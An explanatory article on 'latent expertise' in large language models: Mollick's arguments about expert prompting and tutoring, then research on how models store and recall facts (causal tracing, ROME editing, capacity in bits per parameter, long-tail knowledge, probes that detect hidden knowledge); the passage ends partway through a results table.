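# Latent expertise in large language models: what training stores and how prompting brings it out

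## The claim that models hold expertise they do not show

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text and then writes text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Latent expertise is expert knowledge or skill that such a model holds but does not show in its default behaviour, which is how it answers a plain question with standard settings and no special prompt. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, argued for the idea in *Latent Expertise* (2024), an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing.

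Mollick wrote the essay for companies. He wrote that many managers treated language models as ordinary software that an IT department buys to cut costs. He compared the models to the steam engine, which mattered in the Industrial Revolution because mechanics and craftsmen in many trades adapted it to their own work. In his view, companies would likewise need their own employees to find out what the models can do, because neither consultants nor software vendors could tell them.

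### Mollick's case

Mollick calls the models "forgetful foxes" because they know many things imperfectly. The phrase draws on Isaiah Berlin's division of thinkers into foxes, who know many things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing. Nobody has a list of what the models know, partly because developers keep their training data secret and partly because it is often unclear what a model has learned from the data. Mollick writes that bringing the expertise out is therefore "for now, a job for experts".

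Mollick credits experts with four advantages. They notice when a model has made something up, can tell good work from mediocre work in their field, and know how to explain the job, often because they have taught it. They can also experiment at little cost. Eric von Hippel, one of Mollick's doctoral advisers, pointed out to him that trial and error is expensive in a research laboratory but cheap for someone who already does the task all day.

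Mollick's main example is a tutor. He gave a model two simple prompts (the text a user gives a model to work from), one asking for frameworks for solving a problem and one asking it to act as a tutor. The frameworks were acceptable, but the tutor was poor in ways a teacher would see at once. It threw information at students and asked what they thought they needed to know instead of finding out what they already knew. Mollick then wrote a longer prompt with the instructions he would give a person learning to tutor, and got what he considers a solid tutor.

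Two months earlier, Mollick and Mollick (2024) published a collection of such prompts in *Instructors as Innovators*, consisting largely of numbered steps and prohibitions. One prompt sets up a mentor who helps students connect two topics from a course. The model must ask one question at a time and must not mention any connection itself, since finding the connection is the student's work. Other researchers reused the Mollicks' scheme in *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) to set up language models as encouraging programming teachers, with the rule that the model must not assume students can judge their own understanding.

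Mollick adds that Google tested a version of the tutor prompt against a model it had trained for teaching, and found the two statistically similar on most dimensions. His description fits an experiment by Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*. They compared Google's Gemini 1.0, given a tutoring prompt, with LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Gemini 1.0 trained further on teaching conversations. Learners spent 45 minutes with one of the tutors and then answered seven questions about it. Their answers showed a statistically significant difference between the tutors on only one question. Teachers also scored whole conversations against a long rubric, and their scores differed significantly on two items, both about engaging the student.

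The results so far support Mollick, but when the teachers compared 189 pairs of conversations side by side, they significantly preferred the trained tutor on four of five criteria, including which tutor was most like an excellent human one. They had no preference on accuracy. The learner ratings came from 33 sessions with one tutor and 27 with the other. Samples that small miss all but large differences, so "statistically similar" ratings are weak evidence that the tutors were equally good. A follow-up, *LearnLM* (2024), reported that pedagogy experts again preferred the trained model to the one Google had built it from, this time Gemini 1.5 Pro. Prompting seems to have produced much of the tutoring skill, and training on examples improved it further.

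The essay's medical evidence is weaker. Mollick originally wrote that models "outperform most doctors at diagnosing diseases". A reader commenting on One Useful Thing found that the link led to a single study of replies to questions on social media, which is not how doctors diagnose and is weak support for a general claim. Mollick replied that he had not meant to suggest that models could replace doctors, and pointed to AMIE, a Google research system for diagnostic conversations. The reader objected that AMIE had also been tested in simulated consultations. Mollick agreed and changed the sentence, which now limits the claim to "some studies".

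Even a solid result of this kind would support only part of the claim. A model that diagnoses well as soon as somebody asks may have surprised people with its skill, but it shows that skill by default. The tutor is the better example, because the plain request failed and a longer one worked.

### How developers make a model and how people use it

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a whole common word or a fragment of a rare one. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities also depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. The weights have no index, so even the developer cannot print out what the model has learned.

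Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer runs text from websites, books and other sources through the model, and an algorithm makes small adjustments to the weights to raise the probability of each actual next token. It does this by lowering the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the actual token at position t. Unless the developer filters or reweights the data, each token in a forum post full of errors counts as much as one in a textbook. The resulting base model will continue a crank's text as readily as an expert's.

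Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers train it on example conversations and then reward answers that human raters prefer or that pass automatic checks. Much of a model's default behaviour comes from this stage, including its tone and its readiness to answer. Jurenka and colleagues note that aiming to be helpful can work against teaching, since a helpful assistant will give a student the answer to a homework problem.

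The prompt includes everything the model receives before it starts to answer: the question, any instructions or documents, and the conversation so far. It changes the probabilities of what comes next without changing the weights. Elicitation means getting a model to show knowledge or ability it already has, without supplying that knowledge. Prompts can elicit knowledge or supply it, and many do both.

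To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because of this process, called sampling, the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

Thinking is text that a model generates before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the model can work through a problem before answering. The chatbots of early 2024 did this mainly when a prompt asked for it, and Mollick and Mollick recommended step-by-step instructions to remedy errors in reasoning. Many newer models think without a special prompt. This has changed what counts as latent, because models now do by default some of what once required a clever prompt.

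### Facts, written skills and tacit know-how

"Expertise" covers things that differ a good deal in how a model might hold them and how a researcher might test for them.

Facts are the easiest part of expertise to study because a model's answer to a factual question, such as a drug's half-life, is either right or wrong. Researchers can score thousands of such answers by machine, so most measurements in this field concern facts.

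Other expertise, including part of tutoring, consists of skills that people can write down as instructions. Mollick and Mollick draw on research into human tutors, who state the goal of a session, find out what the student already knows, present material in small steps, and withdraw their help as the student improves. A prompt can include each of these practices as an instruction. A result about facts is weak evidence about such a skill, because a model might correctly state that tutors should check a student's prior knowledge and then lecture the student anyway.

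Tacit know-how is skill that its owner cannot fully put into words. Mollick gives two examples in *The Overhang*, a September 2026 post on One Useful Thing. An accountant glances at a spreadsheet and knows that something is wrong, and a golf professional watches a swing and sees the mistake. Jurenka and colleagues also met this problem when they tried to get a model to teach well by prompting, before they trained their tutor. Prompting worked for simple matters, such as asking for a student's grade level and choosing words to suit. They concluded that most of teaching has too many nuances for a prompt, because the writer has to spell out what to do, when to do it, and all the exceptions.

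Their failure does not settle whether the model lacked the skill or the skill was just hard to elicit. They had more success prompting models to judge a tutor's replies than to write them. A model that recognises good teaching but does not produce it would be a reasonable example of latent expertise. But the comparison is hard to interpret because the judging models could be larger, saw privileged information such as the correct solution, and each assessed one narrow quality at a time.

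People can also apply tacit know-how to a model without stating it, by rejecting drafts. When Mollick had a model make a film trailer for his new book, he could tell within seconds that it was more ominous than the book. He also rejected the first joke and kept the second, without needing a theory of jokes. Because this kind of expertise works through judgement and repeated attempts, an experiment that compares one prompt with another will not measure it.

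### The argument in four premises

Mollick's case can stand as an argument with four premises:

1. Training stores more expertise in a model than its default answers show.
2. Prompts can bring the surplus out.
3. People who know the subject do this better than people who do not.
4. People can rely on what comes out.

Mollick asserts the first three claims, mostly based on examples from his own work. He does not assert the fourth for users in general, and says reliance should depend on the expert's judgement.

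He has since become more specific about what training stores. In *The Overhang* he writes that a model has learned something of Bayesian reasoning, Rogerian therapy and the Toyota Production System, but "tends not to volunteer any of these patterns unless you know to ask". He gives an example from web design. Models often put a small headline above the main one, which designers call an eyebrow, and a user who knows the word can tell the model to stop. The tip is sensible, but suppressing a habit doesn't show that the model held back knowledge.

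*Instructors as Innovators* contains a clearer case for the power of prompts. Models sometimes refuse to do things they are capable of doing, and the Mollicks advise users to ask again or to tell the model that it is capable. Neither remedy adds information about the subject, so if either works, the model must already have had the ability. The tutor prompt is harder to interpret because it contains teaching rules that its authors supplied. The same doubt applies to a many-page prompt for writing job descriptions that Mollick borrowed from the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro.

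The claim that good prompting depends on subject knowledge is also open to dispute. A month before the essay appeared, *Prompt engineering is an expression of cultural capital* (Carrigan, 2024) criticised Mollick's earlier book, *Co-Intelligence*. Sociologists use "cultural capital" to mean the education, vocabulary and ease with language that people get from their families and schools. If good prompting depends mainly on these, an articulate outsider might do as well as a specialist who explains things badly.

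Mollick's 2026 writing gives some support to both sides. In *Management as AI superpower* (*One Useful Thing*, January), he says that experts give better instructions and correct mistakes better, and he describes executive MBA students, few of whom had ever coded, building working prototypes in four days using frameworks from their own fields. In June, in *the twilight of the chatbots*, he cited a study of people using the coding agent Claude Code, in which success was associated with experience of the subject, not with being a software engineer. *The Overhang*, however, gives equal weight to wide knowledge, which lets a person name many methods without having mastered them. He also reports in it that the model GPT-6 Astra made its first version of his trailer in Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, without clear instructions from him. He had not known that it could operate Blender,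 so no expert prompt brought that ability out. He had allowed for such a change with the words "for now" in his 2024 essay.

The Mollicks are cautious throughout about relying on models. They warn that a model can repeat persistent misconceptions from its training data. For example, when asked for the best ways to learn, it may recommend matching lessons to "learning styles", which is a myth. They want an expert to test every tutoring prompt within its topic, and they say students must know enough about a topic to spot what the model invents. Checking takes time even for experts. Mollick cites GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks, in which experts took seven hours on average to do a task themselves and about an hour to check a model's attempt.

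This is hard to reconcile with the essay's larger hope that experts will share their prompts so that anyone can use the expertise in the models. A shared prompt gives users the expert's instructions, refined by much trial and error, but not the expert's ability to notice an invented fact or a mediocre answer. A student who borrows the tutor prompt because she does not know the subject lacks that ability.

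## What training stores in a model

Pretraining has no separate step for storing facts. A model ends up holding facts because they help it predict the next token.

One training text might contain the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". A model that has learned some English but nothing about the Space Needle will spread the probability after "downtown" over many cities, and might give "Seattle" 1%. Training lowers −log p, which is then about 4.6 (using natural logarithms). For every weight, the training algorithm calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower −log p, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. By the time "Seattle" gets 90%, −log p has fallen to about 0.1 and little remains to correct. A single encounter usually changes the probability only a little, so the model learns the fact over repeated encounters, through many small changes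 to weights that it also uses for every other text in the training data.

### How a model retrieves a fact

The large language models discussed here are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Attention adds its output a to the token's vector h, and the feed-forward network adds its output m, so the vector leaves the layer as h + a + m. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer.

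Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, work as a memory. Leaving out constants, such a layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector. Each row of the matrix K is a key, and multiplying it by x gives a number for how well the input matches that key. The function f typically sets negative numbers to zero. The remaining numbers determine how much of each value, a row of V, goes into the output.

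To find out what the keys match, they randomly picked 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they found the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly. Graduate students who read these texts identified at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, a key's texts often ended in the same word, while keys in higher layers responded to subjects such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that followed its key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above chance (0.0004%) but leaves most values unexplained.

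A typical input also activated hundreds of memories in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory. A fact is therefore unlikely to be stored in a single memory. Researchers still use the key-value reading as a working interpretation, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

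Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the moment at which a model retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the researchers record all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
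3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but set one internal state back to its clean value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information on which the answer depended.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer-15 state at the last token of the name to its noise-free value raised the probability by 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward output raised it by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention output by only 1.6. The paper concludes that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall a subject's properties as the model processes the end of its name. It also concludes that attention in higher layers then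 copies the information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

Meng and colleagues tested this idea by editing facts in a model. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one feed-forward matrix W as a memory that returns a value for each key. It replaces W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ so that the key k\* for a subject, such as the Space Needle, returns the value v\* for a new property, such as being in Paris. Here Λ is proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the difference between the new value and the one W currently returns. C summarises the other keys, so that the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

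Successfully editing a fact in a layer does not prove that the layer had stored it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, it measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well ROME could overwrite the fact there. The two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME and similar methods work well even though tracing placed many facts outside the layers they edit.

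This may be partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for causal tracing to explain. But they got similar results with other editing methods, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. In these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They still consider causal tracing informative about where information passes while a model answers, but they see where to change the weights as a different question.

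*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that models edited with ROME were much less reliable when a test used a synonym or stated the fact in reverse than when it used the edited wording. The paper concludes that such edits look more like brittle patterns of tokens than like knowledge.

These experiments give fairly good evidence that a subject's name triggers recall, but much weaker evidence about where the recalled fact is stored. Since the weights have no index, researchers have to find out what a model stores by prompting it or examining its internal states as it runs.

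### Stored text and usable facts

If recall starts from the subject's name, training has to attach the fact to the name. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that this can fail even when a model has memorised the text almost perfectly. A model trained on the web would not give a reliable test, because its training data might have included the test question, so they invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on only their biographies.

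Each biography had six sentences, which gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. One of the invented people, Anya Briar Forger, studied communications and worked for Meta Platforms. Each sentence had about 50 possible templates, such as "was born on" and "came into this world on". After pretraining on all the biographies, the models were trained on questions and answers about half of the people to learn the question format. They were then tested on the same questions about the other half.

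When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, a model with 124 million weights could predict over 99% of the facts as they came up in the text. It then answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Much of that small success came from birth dates, which always followed the name directly. A model more than five times as large, with 1,350 passes over the biographies, also failed. What helped was changing the biographies:

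| Biographies during pretraining | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One version per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One version per person, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five differently worded versions, fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded versions, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Every row contains the same facts about the same people. The model that answered 96.6% of the questions was trained on more phrasings of those facts.

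Allen-Zhu and Li then used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states, to see what had gone wrong. They checked at several points in each biography whether a probe could already predict the employer. With one fixed version per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had learned something like "the person born on this date, in this city, who went to this university, works for Meta" instead of linking Meta to the name Anya Briar Forger. With five reworded and shuffled versions, the probe was almost always right as soon as the name was complete. This fits what Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, and suggests that recall from a name depends on training data that present a fact in several ways.

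Another remedy was to include the questions and answers about half of the people in pretraining instead of adding them afterwards. The model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even with only one biography per person. Varied biographies of some people also raised accuracy for people who had only one. If the same holds outside biographies, a model's knowledge of an obscure topic may improve with training on the many texts about better-known topics of the same kind. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) builds on the same invented biographies and again treats varied wording as crucial for knowledge rather than mere memorisation.

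These results suggest that a model can store facts that are hard to bring out with a prompt. Even the worst model in the table would output the name of Anya's employer if the prompt repeated her biography up to the sentence about her job, but only someone who already had the biography could write that prompt. In a related failure, called the reversal curse, a model can recall a fact in one direction but not in the other.

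The experiment is an extreme case, since the web describes well-known facts in many different ways. The risk is greater for specialised material that everyone copies word for word from one manual or paper. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested only arbitrary facts about people. It is plausible that skills need varied examples in the same way, but their data cannot confirm this.

### How much a model can hold

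Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, used the same kind of invented people to measure how many bits of facts fit into a model. One bit settles a yes-or-no question, and picking one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits. Each person has one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. The place of work adds no bits because it follows from the employer. Multiplying these numbers gives about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so each person takes log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

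Researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters (weights) on facts about up to 10 million people. From the probabilities that a model gave to the correct names and facts, they calculated the minimum amount of information it must have stored, excluding the wording of the surrounding sentences. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When it presented each fact 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

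For a model with 8 billion parameters, the higher figure gives:

8 billion parameters × 2 bits = 16 billion bits

16 billion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2 billion bytes, or about 2 gigabytes

This figure is best treated as an upper limit. It extends the result to a model 16 times larger than the largest in the experiment, and it assumes that training repeats every fact 1,000 times in otherwise clean data. At 1 bit per parameter, the same model would hold about 1 gigabyte. Developers have trained models of this size on 15 trillion tokens. Even at the upper limit, such a model could store only roughly one bit per 940 tokens of training text, so it cannot keep most of the detail in that text.

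Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 2 gigabytes, which is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together. They did not measure the knowledge in those sources, but they believe that the sources' some 20 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of it. The estimate also counts knowledge as items of the form "name, attribute, value", and much of what a textbook teaches does not have that form.

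In the same experiments, models without any feed-forward layers still stored close to 2 bits per parameter, so attention can store facts too. But when each fact was presented only 100 times, removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, which suggests that a transformer stores facts most readily in those layers.

A later estimate is higher. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that every sequence contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. They counted a sequence as memorised to the extent that access to the model shortens its description:

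memorised bits = H(x) − H(x | model)

H(x) is the information in the sequence, and H(x | model) is −log₂ of the probability the trained model assigns to it. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so H(x | model) can be lower than H(x) only if the model has memorized some of the sequence. As the dataset grew, the total difference across all sequences rose and then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the model's size.

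At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 3.6 gigabytes, but this is a measure of random strings rather than facts. Morris and colleagues counted everything that helps a model reproduce its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, although their models also had to learn the English sentences around them. They also checked that the models could recall the facts after further training on questions, a test that has no equivalent for random strings. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the 3.6 figure as a refinement of Allen-Zhu and Li's, which is misleading because the two figures measure different things. Even with the same method, the number changes with the material. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels instead of random text and found about 0.8 bits per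 parameter.

Neither estimate measures how much skill a model can hold. Morris and colleagues distinguish memorisation from generalisation, which is what a model learns about the process that produced the data. A model that can do arithmetic, for example, may give the right value of 2¹⁰⁰ without having stored that answer. When they trained models on increasing amounts of real text, memorisation of individual passages grew until the models were full, then declined as the models began to learn reusable patterns instead. Tutoring or diagnosis presumably depends a good deal on such patterns, and a limit on how many separate facts a model can store is a poor guide to how many patterns it can learn.

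### How often a fact must appear

The capacity experiments repeated every fact equally often, but on the web a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how this frequency affects recall in models whose developers had published the training data. For each question in two large collections, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

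The count is rough. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. People who had the source text in front of them did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents cause the difference. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text, then trained another without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the text. The new model did significantly worse on questions that had had many relevant documents. It did only slightly worse on questions with few relevant documents, because the original model had mostly failed on them too. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the correlation, because it shows that removing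 the documents makes the model lose answers.

They extended the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes and calculated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions (their introduction says 10¹⁵). The larger figure is millions of times the size of the largest BLOOM model, too far beyond the data for the extrapolation to be very reliable. It also assumes that training goes through the data only about once. More repetition can apparently reduce the required size considerably. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model with about 10¹² parameters could memorise every fact in Wikidata, a database with entries on millions of subjects, if training went through them 100 times.

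Adding more web text may help a model learn rare facts less than one would expect, because facts that are rare in one collection are generally rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 in how often facts appeared. Junk text can also reduce how many useful facts a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk, the capacity for useful facts, each presented 100 times, fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, from which a model can learn which sources are rich in facts.

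Much specialist knowledge is rare in this sense, because the number of documents about a fact reflects how many people write about it, not how much it matters to a profession. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) still treat rare knowledge as an unsolved problem and argue that the usual evaluations make failures on it hard to see. But a wrong answer to a plain question could mean either that the model failed to store the fact or that it failed to recall it. Results from a later benchmark, WikiProfile, suggest that newer models fail at recall for many rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents for short factual questions, and they leave open whether other tasks depend on the training data in the same way.

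### What the training data leave out

The extreme case of the retraining experiment is a fact that appears in no training document. Elicitation cannot produce such a fact, because by definition it adds no knowledge. Developers stop collecting training text at some date, so the weights do not contain the results of a drug trial published after that date. They also contain nothing from documents the developer never obtained, such as a clinic's patient records or a company's notes on why it dropped a supplier.

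Some knowledge is never written down. Mollick's golf professional, who sees the mistake in a swing, may never have described what she looks for. Lesson notes, critiques and corrected drafts can still carry traces of such know-how, and a model might learn part of the skill from them. How much it can learn this way is unknown, and the experiments on stored facts do not measure it.

A model cannot recall a fact that was missing from its training data, but it may be able to infer it. Nobody could infer Anya Briar Forger's university from her other details, because Allen-Zhu and Li chose it at random. Many expert questions have less arbitrary answers. For example, a model might infer a new drug's likely side effects from what it has stored about similar drugs. It cannot infer how many patients dropped out of the drug's trial, so someone has to put that number in the prompt or let the model look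 it up. Otherwise the model will still give an answer, and an invented number may look just like a recalled one.

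## Knowledge a model holds but does not state

Three terms help distinguish a fact a model lacks from one it has but fails to produce. Stored knowledge is information in the weights, whether or not any question brings it out. Recallable knowledge is the part the model can produce in answer to some question without looking it up or being given it in the prompt. Stated knowledge is what appears in the answer a user gets.

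The band Oasis, for example, played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. If a user asks which famous band first played there and a model replies "Oasis", it has stated the fact. If it names the wrong band but replies "the Boardwalk" when asked where Oasis first played, it can recall the fact but did not state it the first time. A model may also fail both questions but supply the fact when the prompt contains the Wikipedia article up to the point where the fact appears. It has stored the fact, but few users would ever see it. To the extent that latent expertise consists of facts, it consists of those a model has stored but does not state by default.

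Researchers can observe only what a model states and have to infer what else it knows. In his 2020 essay *GPT 3*, the writer Gwern, who was trying out OpenAI's GPT-3 on poems and parodies, wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". He compared testing a model to giving a child an IQ test, since a child can easily fail on purpose but is unlikely to ace the test by accident. One of his examples is Word in Context, a benchmark about word meanings, on which GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's tests but above 70% with better prompts.

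The first half of Gwern's remark needs some care, because one right answer to a yes-or-no question proves very little, and a prompt may contain the knowledge it seems to bring out. The second half makes claims about hidden knowledge hard to refute, because however many prompts fail, someone can always say the next one might work. Testing such a claim requires a definition of knowledge that a model can fail to meet, and two recent studies each offer one.

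### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a given question, they collect correct answers, including different wordings, and plausible incorrect answers. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and a scoring method then gives each answer a number:

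K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

The full definition averages K over all phrasings of the question. If K is 1, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact under that scoring method.

An external scoring method uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal one can also use the model's intermediate states, as a probe does. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

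Here is an example with invented scores for the question "What is the capital of Australia?":

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Perth | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. The model assigns "Canberra" a higher probability than Melbourne and Perth but a lower one than Sydney, and it ranks "The city of Canberra" above only Perth. The correct answer therefore ranks higher in three of the six pairs, so K = 0.5. The probe scores both correct answers above all three incorrect ones, so K = 1. The model would most often answer "Sydney", although its internal states contain enough information to pick out Canberra.

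Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions that asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. For each question, the researchers collected the model's most likely answer and another 1,000 random samples, which a separate language model marked as correct or incorrect. The reference answer did not come up on 64% of questions, so they added it by hand.

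Two of the three external methods scored an answer by the probability that the model would generate it, with and without an adjustment for length. The third, P(True), showed the model a proposed answer and measured how much probability the model gave to the verdict "correct". The internal method used a linear probe to estimate whether a proposed answer was correct from the model's internal state after it processed the question and answer.

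The probe gave a higher K than every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average advantage over the best external method was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These figures are relative, so a probe that ranked 70% of pairs correctly would have a 40% advantage over a method that ranked 50% correctly. P(True) was always the best external method, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them, much as in Jurenka and colleagues' work on tutoring.

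The study's question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" shows how such a gap can arise. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. In 1,000 samples it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The two correct and four incorrect answers form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Output probability ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

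However, the probe scored "Volvo Buses" at only 0.465 and "Volvo" at 0.080, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every answer on the list. Whether the model counts as knowing this fact therefore depends on the measure. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, also trains a linear probe but reports its average score on correct answers. That average would be only 0.27 here, even though the probe ranked the answers perfectly.

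On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. Gekhman and colleagues found that on 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never generated it. Such cases still made up 7.2% of questions under a stricter count, which required that no wording of the correct answer had come up and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. An answer that never came up could still be one the model generates rarely, since an answer with a 0.1% chance per sample has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The perfect-ranking result is also more fragile than the average K, because a single mislabelled answer can change whether a ranking counts as perfect.

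Little of this knowledge was easy to use. The models' most likely answers were correct on 21.2% of questions. Using the probe to choose the best of the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates, but ensuring that requires already knowing the answer.

The experiment used only one phrasing of each question, although the definition requires every phrasing, so another prompt might have brought out the missing answers.

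### Completing the original text

A probe needs access to a model's internal states, which companies such as OpenAI do not give to outside researchers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines both storage and knowledge by behaviour alone. The paper introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model answers each test item eight times, and its grade g is the share of answers that are correct, excluding any that a grader cannot clearly mark as correct or incorrect.

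- A model has stored a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of two items that contain the original text up to the fact.
- A model knows a fact if g is above 0.5 on all four of a set of questions without that text.

One of the facts comes from the article on Love and Money, a band formed in Glasgow in 1985 by three former members of another band, Friends Again, and the bassist Bobby Paterson. In both storage tests, the model sees the text describing this, cut off just before Paterson's name. In one test it has to complete the sentence, and in the other it has to answer a question about the bassist. In the knowledge test, the model doesn't see the article. The direct question is who the bassist was, and the reverse question is which band Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again. Each question has two phrasings, one close to the article and one more conversational.

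Calderon and colleagues ran 13 models from Google and OpenAI and collected about 4.5 million answers. They turned thinking off for the storage tests, because a model that thinks might work out a fact that it had not stored. They ran the knowledge tests with and without thinking. The table shows some of the results as percentages of all facts:

| Model | Stored | Stored but not known without thinking | Stored but not known even with thinking |
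|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 25.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 33.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 35.5 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 29.9 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 40.2 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 13.5 | 13.0 |

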